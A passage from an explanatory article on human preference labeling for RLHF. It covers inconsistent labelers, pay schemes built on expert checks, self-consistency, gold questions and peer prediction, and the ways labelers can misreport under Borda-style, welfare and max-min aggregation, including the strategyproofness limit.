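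Which groups look unreliable can also depend on the standard used to judge them. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, studied safety ratings of AI-generated images. Higher scores from the Latinx and East Asian groups were the weakest sign of a more severe violation when the standard was experts who followed written guidelines, but the Black groups' scores were the weakest sign when the standard was the rest of the crowd. Mishra and colleagues warn against using such results to exclude groups, and suggest choosing, within every group, the raters who respond most clearly to severity. This may still favor the members whose views are closest to the chosen standard.

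To judge a filter fairly, a developer could compare the average answers of removed and kept labelers on questions not used in the filtering. Repeatedly removing the same number of people at random would show how many labels flip by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting labelers this way produces a better reward model.

Their results suggest that changing the questions may work better than removing labelers. They found no separate cluster of bad labelers, and inconsistency varied more than four times as much between harm themes as between labelers. They suggest leaving greetings out of preference data, letting labelers answer "unsure" and, like Coyne, collecting separate labels for separate qualities.

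### Weak preferences

Labels that vary with context can still be useful for training. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses response A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a developer can reasonably use that preference. The Bradley-Terry model already handles this case, and would give A a reward 1.10 higher than B's.

A strict consistency filter would distort that preference. The person would give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 50% for someone guessing. If the developer kept only the matching answers, A would be chosen in 90% of them, and the fitted gap would double to 2.20. The gap doubles for a preference of any strength, because requiring two matching answers squares the odds. The filter also wouldn't remove all the answers of someone with no preference, since half would match by luck and would still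 be split evenly between A and B.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the Bradley-Terry approach can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a reaction to wording or order. Pure guessing weakens a pooled reward without favoring either response, but a shared reaction to wording creates a preference that nobody holds. Showing the two responses in random order is an easy way to protect against labelers' habits of favoring the first or second response, because it turns those habits into ordinary noise.

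Keeping only strong preferences is one way to avoid unstable answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this when testing reward models, using only pairs where a labeler had called one response "much better". This makes the test cleaner, but training also depends on the pairs that are close. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the reward model lost nearly all its signal, but reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Unsure labelers would do less damage than reversed labels, because they would still get about half of the close pairs right.

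## Paying labelers for careful and honest answers

Checks on a finished dataset can reveal unstable answers, but only after the company has paid for them. The company can also tie pay to the checks, which gives labelers a reason to read carefully.

People who are paid whether or not they do the work may do it badly, as reportedly happened at Scale AI. *Internal docs*, Blum's investigation for the business magazine Inc., reported that unqualified contractors had flooded a Scale project for training Google's Gemini models with shoddy work. According to Landymore's account of Inc.'s findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into …*, contractors in a program intended for experts submitted gibberish, false information and AI-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024. Former contractors said that many of these people were still paid because Scale couldn't catch them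 all, and that some who lost access came back through a VPN, which hides a user's location.

A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything. Inc.'s evidence came from internal documents and former contractors and doesn't establish how much bad data reached Google. The spam also included written text, which is easier to recognize as junk than a careless choice between two responses.

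The reported countermeasures were crude, with memos calling for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document Practices* cites Business Insider's finding that Scale's spreadsheets marked some workers as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned". Labelers have less reason to work carefully if they can lose their jobs anyway.

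### Pay and hidden effort

The company's basic difficulty is that it can't see how carefully anyone reads. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a labeler's effort with a single number, η, the share of comparisons on which the labeler takes care. On all the others, the labeler flips a coin. The company first announces how pay will depend on the result of some check, and the labeler then chooses η. Each side wants to maximize its own payoff:

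$$\text{labeler:}\;\; \mathbb{E}[G(w)] - C(\eta) \qquad\qquad \text{company:}\;\; V(\eta) - \mathbb{E}[w]$$

Here w is the pay, G(w) is what the money is worth to the labeler, C(η) is the burden of the effort on the labeler, and V(η) is the value of careful labels to the company. Liu and colleagues assume that labelers dislike risk, and that each further improvement in care burdens the labeler at least as much as the last and is worth no more to the company than the last. The offer must also be good enough for the labeler to accept the job.

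If the company could observe η, it would pay for the level it wanted. Because it has to rely on a noisy check, it is somewhat worse off, and Liu and colleagues ask how quickly this loss shrinks as the company checks more answers. The labelers in their model misreport only to save effort and don't care how the finished chatbot behaves, so a careful answer is automatically an honest one.

### Checking labelers against experts or themselves

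The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same comparisons and count how often the labeler agrees. This works poorly when tastes differ. Suppose a careful labeler and an expert each pick the more popular response in 70% of pairs. They will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while someone who guesses will agree with the expert 50% of the time. Telling the careful labeler from the guesser with a 5% chance of error in each direction takes about 420 checked comparisons.

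Liu and colleagues proved a lower limit on the errors of any such test, even one that uses the exact share of people who prefer each response. They calculated this limit for four preference datasets. On three, the company would need to check 100 to 500 comparisons per labeler to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If a labeler makes 1,000 comparisons a week and the company reviews the work weekly, its experts would have to redo a few hundred of them. The company might as well hire the experts to do the labeling, but it would then need a way to check their work.

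Expert checks are also unfair to labelers with minority tastes. A careful labeler whose tastes are opposite to the expert's, and who picks the more popular response in only 30% of pairs, agrees with the expert 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If pay depends on agreement, this labeler earns more by flipping a coin than by answering honestly, and even more by imitating the expert.

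Liu and colleagues recommend the self-consistency check instead, which compares labelers with themselves. They model the chance that a labeler gives the same answer twice as

$$P(\text{same answer}) \;=\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta\,(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where δ measures how much a careful labeler's answers vary. At δ = 0.2, someone who always takes care repeats 90% of their answers. Suppose the company repeats 20 comparisons and pays a bonus for at least 15 matching answers:

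| Labeler | Agrees with the expert | Repeats own answer | Earns the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with tastes like the expert's | 58% | 90% | 98.9% |
| Careful, with opposite tastes | 42% | 90% | 98.9% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 2.1% |
| Always picks the longer response | Depends on the pairs | 100% | 100% |

A labeler with minority preferences now earns exactly as much as one with majority preferences. But a labeler who always picks the longer response earns even more, without reading either one. A labeler who guesses can also earn well by keeping notes, recognizing repeated comparisons, and giving the same answers again.

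A self-consistency check also penalizes labelers who are honestly unsure. A careful labeler who is only 75% likely to pick the response they favor in each pair will earn the bonus 18% of the time. They would earn it more often by following a fixed rule, such as always picking the longer response. The check therefore protects labelers with firm but unusual opinions, but gives undecided ones a reason to pretend to be sure.

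The check separates careful labelers from guessers better than an expert does only if careful answers are stable enough. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a 68% repeat rate, which corresponds to a δ of 0.64 if all the participants were careful. The 68% rate is still higher than the 58% agreement with an expert in the example above. On clear pairs, where the labeler and the expert each pick the popular response 95% of the time, they would agree on 90.5%, and an expert's answer could be the better test.

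### Setting the bonus

Suppose taking care over a whole batch costs a labeler $10 of effort, and the company offers the bonus for at least 15 matches out of 20. Taking care instead of guessing raises the chance of earning the bonus from 2.1% to 98.9%, so the bonus must be at least $10.33 to make the effort worthwhile. If careful labelers repeat only 68% of their answers, their chance of earning the bonus falls to 34%, and the minimum bonus rises to about $31.

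These figures assume that labelers read either everything or nothing, but in practice they can also read only part of the batch carefully. Suppose every comparison takes the same effort and the labeler is equally careful both times a question appears. With a bonus of $11, the labeler then does best by reading about 84% of the comparisons and guessing at the rest, which still earns the bonus 90% of the time. The company would have to offer a bonus of about $47 to make reading everything worthwhile.

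Raising the pass mark works much better. If the labeler needs 17 matches, a bonus of about $11.60 is enough to make full care the best choice, because a less careful labeler now runs a serious risk of missing the bonus. But even a careful labeler misses it 13% of the time through bad luck.

Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii had found that when people can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, the company's loss under a bonus contract shrinks exponentially with the number of checks, n. Liu and colleagues analyzed this problem in general and proved that when effort can take any value, the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). More checks make the result more predictable, so labelers can aim closer to the pass mark and save effort.

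In theory, paying labelers in proportion to their agreement rate is better than paying the bonus. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, and provably no contract can make it shrink faster. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the loss to about a quarter, while under the bonus it falls to a little under half.

In the $10 example, the company could pay $25 times the amount by which the agreement rate exceeds 50%. A guesser would earn nothing on average, and a careful labeler would earn $10. Each comparison read carefully would then raise the labeler's expected pay by just enough to make up for the effort, so a multiplier slightly above $25 would make full care the best choice. The standard deviation of a careful labeler's pay would be $1.68, compared with $3.94 under the $11.60 bonus, which matters because people who dislike risk want extra pay to accept it.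 If labelers cared only about their average pay, the company would lose nothing by making only one check.

A practical problem with proportional pay is that a labeler who matches fewer than half of the repeats would owe money. The company could deduct the amount owed from a base wage, if the law and the platform allow it.

Liu and colleagues also simulated both kinds of contract on the four datasets. Self-consistency checks generally cost the company less than expert checks, and the advantage was largest on a dataset where people were often nearly evenly split. But no human labelers took part, and the main simulations set δ at 0.02, which meant that careful labelers repeated 99% of their answers. The paper reports the same general pattern for other values of δ.

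### Gold questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, studies gold questions as a basis for pay. It extends the bonus result to a broad class of statistical tests, including some with a different model of effort. In one version, a careless labeler judges every question less sharply, rather than guessing at random on some of them. The model multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number θ, which runs from 0 for a guesser to 1 for a fully careful labeler.

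Liu and colleagues again find that the risk of missing the bonus shrinks slowly as the company adds questions. In an ordinary statistical test, the quantity being measured stays fixed as data accumulate, but a labeler can respond to a more accurate test by reducing their effort to the least that still lets them pass comfortably.

Two criteria for gold questions follow from the theory. A gold question should have a nearly certain answer, because if a question could easily go either way, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the labeler was paying attention. It should also look like the ordinary questions, or labelers can pick it out, answer it carefully and guess at everything else.

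To find such questions cheaply, Liu and colleagues use an existing reward model, which predicts the chance that people prefer one response in a pair to the other. They keep the pairs where this chance is furthest from 50% and suggest having human experts make the final selection. They tested this with a Skywork reward model on six datasets of human preferences. Among the 10% of pairs the model was most certain about, its prediction matched the human label over 90% of the time on most datasets. They recommend using between a few tens and about a hundred gold questions, because labelers can learn to recognize a small set.

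The most certain pairs may be too easy, though. Suppose the gap in reward is 10. A labeler with θ at 1 is almost always right, but a labeler with θ at 0.5 is still right 99.3% of the time. With a gap of 4, they would be right 98% and 88% of the time. Very easy pairs are enough to identify people who click at random, but somewhat harder pairs are better for identifying people who skim.

Liu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 90 labelers on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Some checks were gold questions chosen by the reward model. Others were ordinary-looking comparisons with an added instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common attention check in surveys. For each type, the researchers compared the accuracy of labelers who got every check right with that of labelers who missed at least one, using the remaining questions. The difference in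 accuracy was larger when labelers were grouped by their answers to the gold questions.

Gold questions therefore seem to predict the quality of other answers better than obvious instructions do. The experiment doesn't establish that gold questions make people work harder, although the researchers suggest they influence behavior more strongly. Some of the gap could also come from differences in taste, because the researchers counted an answer as accurate if it matched the dataset's label. Someone with unusual preferences could miss a gold question and look inaccurate on the rest for the same reason.

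That possibility matters more when pay depends on the result. A pooled reward model is most certain where nearly everyone in its training data agreed, whether about a fact or a matter of taste. If 95% of the labelers came from high-income families, the model could predict with high confidence that students prefer other content to information about Pell Grants. A low-income labeler would then lose part of the bonus for answering honestly. To avoid this, a developer can limit gold questions to responses with plain errors, such as answering the wrong question, and check whether careful labelers from different groups pass at similar rates.

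Gold questions can also catch the labeler who always picks the longer response. If the shorter response is correct in half of 20 gold questions, this labeler gets ten right and misses a pass mark of 15. The developer has to create this balance deliberately, because gold questions chosen using a reward model that favors length would tend to have long correct answers.

Labelers who hand the job to a chatbot are harder to guard against. A pair that is easy for a reward model will probably be easy for a chatbot too, and a chatbot can be highly consistent. Supervisors on the Scale project reportedly relied on ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting AI-written text, but a labeler who only clicks on one of two responses writes no text for such a tool to check, so the company could be paying human rates for an AI's judgment.

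### Paying by comparison with other labelers

Gold questions don't work when nobody knows the correct answer and people reasonably disagree. Peer prediction pays labelers according to how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest version would pay two labelers for giving the same answer, but then anyone who expects to be in the minority would earn more by reporting what they think the majority will say. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, use answers to related questions to give labelers a better incentive to be honest.

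Suppose there are three responses to a prompt. Ann compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Cara compares C with A. Each of them reports +1 for preferring the first response and −1 for preferring the second. If s stands for a person's report, Ann's payment is

$$s_{\text{Ann}}\,s_{\text{Ben}} \;-\; s_{\text{Ann}}\,s_{\text{Cara}}$$

She gets 2 points if she matches Ben but not Cara, loses 2 if she matches Cara but not Ben, and gets nothing otherwise.

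If Ann prefers A to B, this is some evidence that A is strong and B is weak. She should therefore expect C to do better against B than against A, so Ben is more likely than Cara to report +1. Ann's best report is therefore her honest one, +1. If she prefers B, the same reasoning makes −1 her best report.

The argument relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if people usually choose A over B and B over C, they choose A over C more reliably than they make either of those choices. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this condition whenever the scores differ. Chen and colleagues also assume that all labelers' impressions come from the same comparison model, and that no response looks better than another before anyone has read them.

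For example, suppose one response is best, one is in the middle and one is worst, but Ann doesn't know which is which. People choose the best over the middle one 80% of the time, the middle one over the worst 80% of the time, and the best over the worst 90% of the time. If Ann prefers A to B, she should expect a +1 from Ben with 60% probability and from Cara with 40% probability. On average, honesty then earns her 0.4 points, lying loses her 0.4, and guessing earns nothing.

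Each point would have to be worth at least $1.25 to cover 50 cents of effort. Ann's pay for a single comparison could then rise or fall by $2.50, so a company would probably calculate her pay over a large batch.

If Ben and Cara are honest, Ann does best by being honest too, so honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by being the only one to change. Another equilibrium is for everyone to report the opposite of what they think, which leaves all the matches, and therefore the pay, the same. Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck showed in earlier work that, without extra information about the likely answers, no payment rule can make labelers earn strictly more by being honest than by all reversing their answers. If everyone always reports +1, everyone earns zero. Chen and colleagues proved that labelers earn at least as much when all are honest as in any equilibrium where they all use the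 same strategy.

However, the proof considers only strategies based on a labeler's private impression of which response is better. Real labelers can also see how long the responses are. If all three pick the longer response, Ann will match Ben two-thirds of the time and Cara one-third of the time, which earns her an average of 0.67 points, compared with only 0.4 when she read honestly. As long as Ben and Cara choose by length, she has no reason to start reading.

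Another result in the paper helps explain why. When the others are honest, the report with the highest expected pay is also the one most likely to make the three answers fit a single ranking. Honest judgments are noisy and sometimes form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, but judgments based on length never do.

Ann's incentives also change if she knows that her preferences are the opposite of Ben's and Cara's. In the example above, an honest answer would then lose her 0.4 points on average, and a lie would earn her 0.4. If she doesn't realize her tastes are unusual, she will still answer honestly but earn less for it than the others do.

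Even people in the majority can lose money by being honest. In the earlier case where the Borda count picked the wrong response, 60% of people preferred A to B, 90% preferred B to C, and 60% preferred A to C. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which would require at least 90% to prefer A to C. If the company uses honest answers about C to pay people for comparing A with B, a labeler who reports preferring A loses 0.6 points on average, while one who reports preferring B earns 0.6.

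Chen and colleagues tested the mechanism on people's sushi preferences and on data from the music service Last.fm. Neither dataset fits their assumptions perfectly, but people still had a stronger incentive to report honestly than to misreport. This suggests that the mechanism may tolerate moderate differences in taste. However, an average across the crowd could hide a group that loses by being honest, and neither dataset involved chatbot responses.

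The mechanism also needs extra labels. A standard dataset often has two responses per prompt, but Ann's payment requires a third response and two more comparisons. Adding the missing comparisons to an existing dataset can make it up to six times as large.

### Paying for agreement between rankings

A newer mechanism has labelers rank several responses and pays each labeler for agreeing with one randomly chosen peer. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement with the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs that two people put in opposite orders. Four responses form six pairs. If one labeler ranks them A, B, C, D and another B, A, C, D, they disagree only about A and B, so they agree on five of the six pairs.

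Chen and colleagues warn that paying people for agreement can make them hide minority opinions. If a conference reviewer expects the others to call nearly every paper acceptable, this payment encourages the reviewer to do the same, even for a paper that seems weak. Asking reviewers to compare papers reduces this problem. Even if a reviewer expects every paper to be accepted, their only basis for predicting which of two papers others will rank higher is their own impression of which is better.

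Their theorem assumes that the responses have a true order of quality, which every labeler sees with some noise. Labelers can differ in accuracy, which the earlier mechanism didn't allow, and may know much more about the responses than they report. The theorem also assumes that each labeler is more likely to see any two responses in the right order than in the wrong one, and that every order is equally likely before the labelers read the responses.

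For any given amount, honesty gives a labeler the best chance of earning at least that much under these assumptions, so it is the best choice even for someone who dislikes risk. With a payment like Ann's, honesty is only guaranteed to earn the most on average, so such a labeler might still answer dishonestly, accepting a lower average for steadier pay.

The guarantee allows for differences in accuracy but not for opposite tastes. Suppose 80% of labelers rank other content above grant information, the company pays a dollar for each pair on which two labelers agree, and everyone else is honest. A low-income labeler who prefers the grant information would expect to earn 20 cents for an honest answer about such a pair and 80 cents for a false one. The labeler only has to know what most people prefer, which is easy to guess in this case.

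Labelers could also coordinate on something they can all see. Chen and colleagues proved that honesty pays best among possible equilibria only if labelers can't use an outside ordering of the responses. If labelers all see the responses in the same order and rank them in that order, they will agree on every pair. Showing each labeler a different random order prevents this, but they could still all rank the responses by length.

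In simulations and a test on the sushi data, honest rankings tended to earn more than the alternatives. Payments also tracked the quality of a labeler's ranking more closely than payments under the other mechanisms the researchers tested. Quality here means closeness to a shared order, so the result has little bearing on labelers whose preferences differ from that order.

Both of these mechanisms assume that labelers form an impression of each response without effort and choose only whether to report it. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose a model in which labelers choose both how hard to work and whether to tell the truth. They list three properties a good payment scheme should have: Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility and Effort Competitiveness. Going by the names, the first would rule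 out equilibria in which nobody reads the responses, the second would make honesty an equilibrium in some sense, and the third would reward effort. They hope to prove that their scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, has all three.

### When labelers want to change the model

All these schemes assume that labelers care only about money and effort. But a labeler may also want the finished model to recommend a particular product, and some of the checks do nothing to prevent this. A labeler who always votes for responses that mention the product will pass every self-consistency check, and can pass the gold questions by answering honestly whenever the product doesn't come up.

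Peer prediction does at least make lying cost the labeler money. At $1.25 per point, Ann loses an average of $1 each time she gives a false answer instead of an honest one, so 500 false answers would cost her about $500. An ordinary labeler has too little influence on the model for that to be worthwhile, but a company selling the product might consider $500 a low price for advertising it.

Lying also costs a labeler less when others lie too. If 30% of the other labelers report the opposite of what they think, a false answer costs Ann only about 40 cents. At 50% it costs her nothing, and above 50% she earns more by lying. To deter an organized group, the company would have to base payments on how much the group values changing the model, which the group has no reason to reveal.

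## When a labeler gains by misreporting

A labeler who cares how the finished model behaves has a reason to lie only if false answers can bring that behavior closer to what they want. That depends on how the developer combines the labels. Lying can work under pooled training because it ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule under which voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

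Suppose five labelers compare responses A, B and C, and always pick the one they like better. Three of them rank the responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 0.8. B averages 0.7, so A gets the top reward. But the two who favor B can change the result by pretending that they like A least:

| Reports | A's average win rate | B's | C's |
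|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| One supporter of B reports B, C, A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Both supporters of B report B, C, A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| A's three supporters also report A, C, B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

B's supporters already say that they prefer B to A, so they lie only about whether A is better than C. That lie is enough to reverse which of A and B the model favors. If labelers compare every pair equally often, A's Bradley-Terry score is 0.41 higher than B's when fitted to the honest labels, but 0.31 lower when fitted to the false ones. With τ at 0.1 and a starting model that writes A and B equally often, the policy trained on honest labels writes A 58 times as often as B, while the policy trained on false labels writes B 21 times as often as A.

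A's supporters can retaliate by ranking B last. A then wins again, but C gets a higher reward than B, even though all five labelers like C least.

### Testing whether a rule is strategyproof

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a formal definition of strategyproofness for RLHF. Let D_i be labeler i's honest labels, D̃_i any false ones, and D_−i everyone else's labels. Let π̂ be the policy that the training method produces from all the labels, and J_i(π̂) the average utility that labeler i gets from it. The method is strategyproof if

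$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i\big(\hat\pi(D_i, D_{-i})\big)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i\big(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i})\big)\big]$$

for every labeler, every way of lying and every set of labels from the others. Both sides use the labeler's true utility, since that is what the labeler cares about. A weaker version, ε-strategyproofness, allows a lie to gain the labeler at most ε.

A single counterexample is enough to show that a rule lets labelers gain by misreporting. To look for one, we choose some true utilities, work out which policy honest labels would produce, change one person's labels, and check whether that person prefers the new policy. Under Borda count, a labeler can gain without coordinating with anyone. When only one of B's supporters lies, A and B tie, so breaking ties at random gives that labeler a 50% chance of getting B, up from zero.

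Proving that a rule is strategyproof requires covering every case. A majority vote between two responses is strategyproof, because voting for the response you like less can only help it win. A rule that always follows the same labeler is also strategyproof, but it is a bad rule because it ignores everyone else.

Kleine Buening and colleagues represent each response as a list of numbers, its features, and give each labeler a weight for every feature. A response's utility to a labeler is the weighted sum of its features. Honest labelers choose between responses with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for their own weights, so they occasionally pick the one with lower utility. Dishonest labelers answer as though they had different weights.

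Under this definition, people misreport if they answer more decisively than they feel, even if exaggerating doesn't change which response they favor in any pair. This exaggeration matters for methods that try to measure how strongly people feel.

### Manipulating average welfare

A developer who knows which labeler gave each label can fit a separate reward to each labeler and choose the policy with the highest average welfare. One such method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, uses cautious estimates of the rewards to allow for limited data. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this method isn't strategyproof, which means a labeler can sometimes gain by misreporting. This is true even with unlimited labels, when the caution no longer matters.

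Their example has two labelers and two responses. Call the labelers Dan, who cares only about detail, and Wendy, who cares only about warmth. Their weights for detail and warmth are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Response a has features (½, ½), so it is moderately detailed and moderately warm. Response b has features (¾, 0), so it is more detailed but not warm at all. Dan lies by answering as though his weights were (1, −1), which means pretending to dislike warmth:

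| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Dan's true utility | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Wendy's true utility | 0.5 | 0 |
| True average | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Dan's utility according to his false labels | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average according to the labels | 0.25 | 0.375 |

If Dan is honest, the policy writes a. If he lies, it writes b, which raises his utility from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers average welfare from 0.5 to 0.375.

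Dan's labels wouldn't look strange. When comparing a with b, he picks b 68% of the time if he lies, compared with 56% if he is honest. He can also get b to win without pretending to dislike warmth. If he answers as though he cared slightly more than twice as much about detail as he does, he picks b just over 62% of the time, and b still wins.

The students in the college-aid example could do the same. With honest labels, a method that averages individually fitted rewards would correctly favor grant information. But if all the high-income students picked other content 93% of the time instead of 73%, the method would estimate its value to them as 2.6 instead of 1, and would favor other content.

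Remedies for honest disagreement therefore conflict with remedies for dishonesty. If a method gives strong preferences more weight than pooled training does, labelers have a reason to exaggerate how strong their preferences are.

### Manipulating max-min training

Max-min training, which chooses the policy that gives the worst-off labeler the most value, encourages labelers to appear badly off. In another example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, the two responses and Dan's weights are the same as before, but the other labeler now has weights (½, ½). Response a is worth 0.5 to both labelers. Response b is worth 0.75 to Dan and 0.375 to the other labeler, so max-min training chooses a if both report honestly.

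If Dan again pretends to dislike warmth, response a seems worthless to him. The worst-off labeler then appears to get 0 from a and 0.375 from b, so a max-min method that has to pick one response switches to b. The other labeler's true utility falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Average welfare rises slightly, from 0.5 to 0.5625, but the lie defeats the purpose of max-min training, which is to protect the person who does worst.

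A policy that can mix the two responses limits the damage but doesn't remove Dan's incentive. It would write b 57% of the time, which gives Dan a true utility of 0.64. He could push that share higher by pretending to dislike warmth even more.

### Overstating a feature that nobody cares about

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a single labeler can destroy nearly all the welfare a policy could have provided. In their example, one labeler disagrees with all the others and claims to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

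Suppose there are eleven labelers, and the developer caps each labeler's weight at 10. Ten care only about accuracy and give it a weight of 1. The eleventh cares only about British spelling and gives it a weight of 1. One response is accurate and worth about 1 to each of the ten. The other is useless to them. It is full of semicolons and has a trace of British spelling, and the spelling makes it worth 0.01 to the eleventh labeler.

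Honest labels produce the accurate response. The eleventh labeler could exaggerate their love of British spelling, but even at the maximum weight of 10, the second response would seem to be worth only 0.1 to them. If they instead claim to give semicolons the maximum weight, the response seems to be worth nearly 10 to them because it has so many. With the example's numbers, this is just enough to outweigh the other ten labelers combined.

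The policy then writes the response full of semicolons. Average welfare falls by a factor of about a thousand, from about 0.91 to 0.0009, while the eleventh labeler gains only 0.01. Reducing the trace of British spelling further can bring the loss arbitrarily close to total.

To tell this lie, the labeler would pick the semicolon-filled response every time, when honest answers would be close to evenly split. A finite set of one-sided labels is consistent with an arbitrarily strong preference, so the cap determines how much influence such a labeler can get. Lowering the cap to 1 would stop this lie from working, because the ten honest labelers would outweigh the dishonest one ten to one. But it would also prevent the low-income student's ten-point preference for grant information from counting fully.

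### The limit on strategyproof methods

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that no rule can, in general, both reward honesty and produce high average welfare. With k labelers, any strategyproof method (one under which no labeler gains by misreporting) can deliver as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case.

This loss is much larger than the unavoidable loss with honest labelers. At β = 5, Nash learning guarantees a distortion of at most 2.53, regardless of the number of labelers. A strategyproof method with 1,000 labelers can have a distortion of 1,000, even if the developer has unlimited labels from each person and knows who gave each one.

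The proof turns a training method into a voting rule. In the election, k voters rank all the options. Each option is treated as a response, and each voter is assigned a utility of 1 for their top choice, slightly less than 1 for their second choice, and almost nothing for the rest. The training method is run on the labels that these voters would give, and the response it chooses wins the election. If the training method is strategyproof, the voting rule must be too, because a voter who could gain from a false ranking could gain from the matching false labels.

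The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to voting rules that always pick a single winner from voters' rankings. If such a rule is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by lying, and at least three options can win, then it must be a dictatorship, in which the same voter's top choice always wins. A strategyproof training method of this kind must therefore either obey one labeler or be able to produce at most two responses, whatever the labelers report.

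A method that always follows one labeler and a method limited to two responses can both produce very low average welfare. Suppose a method always follows one of ten labelers, who values response x at 1 and response y at 0.99, while the other nine value y at 1 and x at 0. The method outputs x, for an average welfare of 0.1, when y would have given 0.999. With k labelers, the same example gives close to 1/k of the best possible welfare. A method limited to two responses does even worse if every labeler's favorite is a response it never outputs.

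### Choosing at random

A policy doesn't have to give the same response every time, so the proof also has to cover rules that choose at random. One such rule picks a labeler at random and gives that person's favorite response. It is strategyproof, because a labeler's answers matter only if that labeler is picked, and then honest answers get them the response they want most. In the last example it would do well, choosing y nine times out of ten.

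Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore use a different population for random rules. Each of ten labelers has a favorite response that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. All ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Picking a labeler at random always selects one person's favorite, which gives an average welfare of about 0.1, while the shared second choice would have given 0.99.

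For other random rules, they rely on a theorem Gibbard published in 1978. As they state it, every strategyproof rule of this kind is a random mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two fixed options. The two-option rules don't help, because if the list of possible shared choices is long enough, at least one choice will hardly ever come up.

This argument seems to miss a case, though. Another strategyproof rule picks a labeler at random and then flips a coin between that person's two favorites. It is neither a mixture of dictatorships nor limited to two fixed options, and in the example it would deliver about 55% of the best possible welfare. If each labeler instead has two private favorites and the shared response is everyone's third choice, the rule's share drops back down to about 10%. The argument about random rules therefore seems to need more cases than this single population,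 although the argument about deterministic methods does not.

If the theorem holds, no method can guarantee more than 1/k. Picking a labeler at random and using their favorite response guarantees 1/k when no utility is negative, because each labeler has a one in k chance of getting their favorite, and the best shared policy can't give anyone more utility than their favorite would.

The theorem assumes that labelers can have any preferences and that the developer cannot charge them for their influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the theorem's conclusion with a rule based on the median labeler, but this rule requires extra assumptions about the policies available to the developer.

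### Rules that are harder to manipulate

Some rules that aren't fully strategyproof still resist common lies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests replacing Borda-like averaging with less manipulable rules, including ones that always choose the response that beats every other in a majority vote, if there is one. In the example with five labelers, A beats both B and C whether or not B's supporters lie, so both such a rule and Nash learning would choose A.

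But a single labeler can still manipulate Nash learning. Suppose three labelers rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B. A beats B and C by two votes to one each, so the Nash policy always writes A. If the labeler who likes B best reports B, C, A, the majorities form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The Nash policy then writes each response a third of the time.

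This lie is risky, because the labeler's least favorite response now also appears a third of the time. If the labeler values B at 1 and C at 0, lying helps them only if they value A at less than 0.5. B's supporters gained more by lying under Borda count, since their lie replaced A with B and never produced C.

Lies like these work because a false answer about one pair of responses affects the choice between another pair. Voting separately on each issue prevents this, and according to Stanford's textbook chapter on aggregation, it is strategyproof when voters' preferences are separable, meaning that what a voter wants on one issue doesn't depend on how the others turn out. But labelers' preferences often aren't separable, according to the chapter. Someone may want a more helpful answer only if it isn't more dangerous, so separate votes on helpfulness and harmlessness could still give that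 person a reason to lie.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found conditions under which RLHF comes close to voting issue by issue. If labelers' choices contain no noise, they can lie about which response they prefer but not about how strongly they prefer it. In this limit, RLHF in their model becomes a strategyproof rule. When labelers are honest but noisy, the difference between RLHF's policy and the strategyproof rule's policy shrinks exponentially as labelers become more decisive. For a labeler whose smallest utility gap on any question is 1, the relevant factor in the bound on this difference is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. For a smallest gap of 5, it is about 0.007.

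Decisive labelers therefore have less room to exaggerate, but, as in the college-aid example, their answers also contain less information about how strongly they feel.

### Whether real labelers do this

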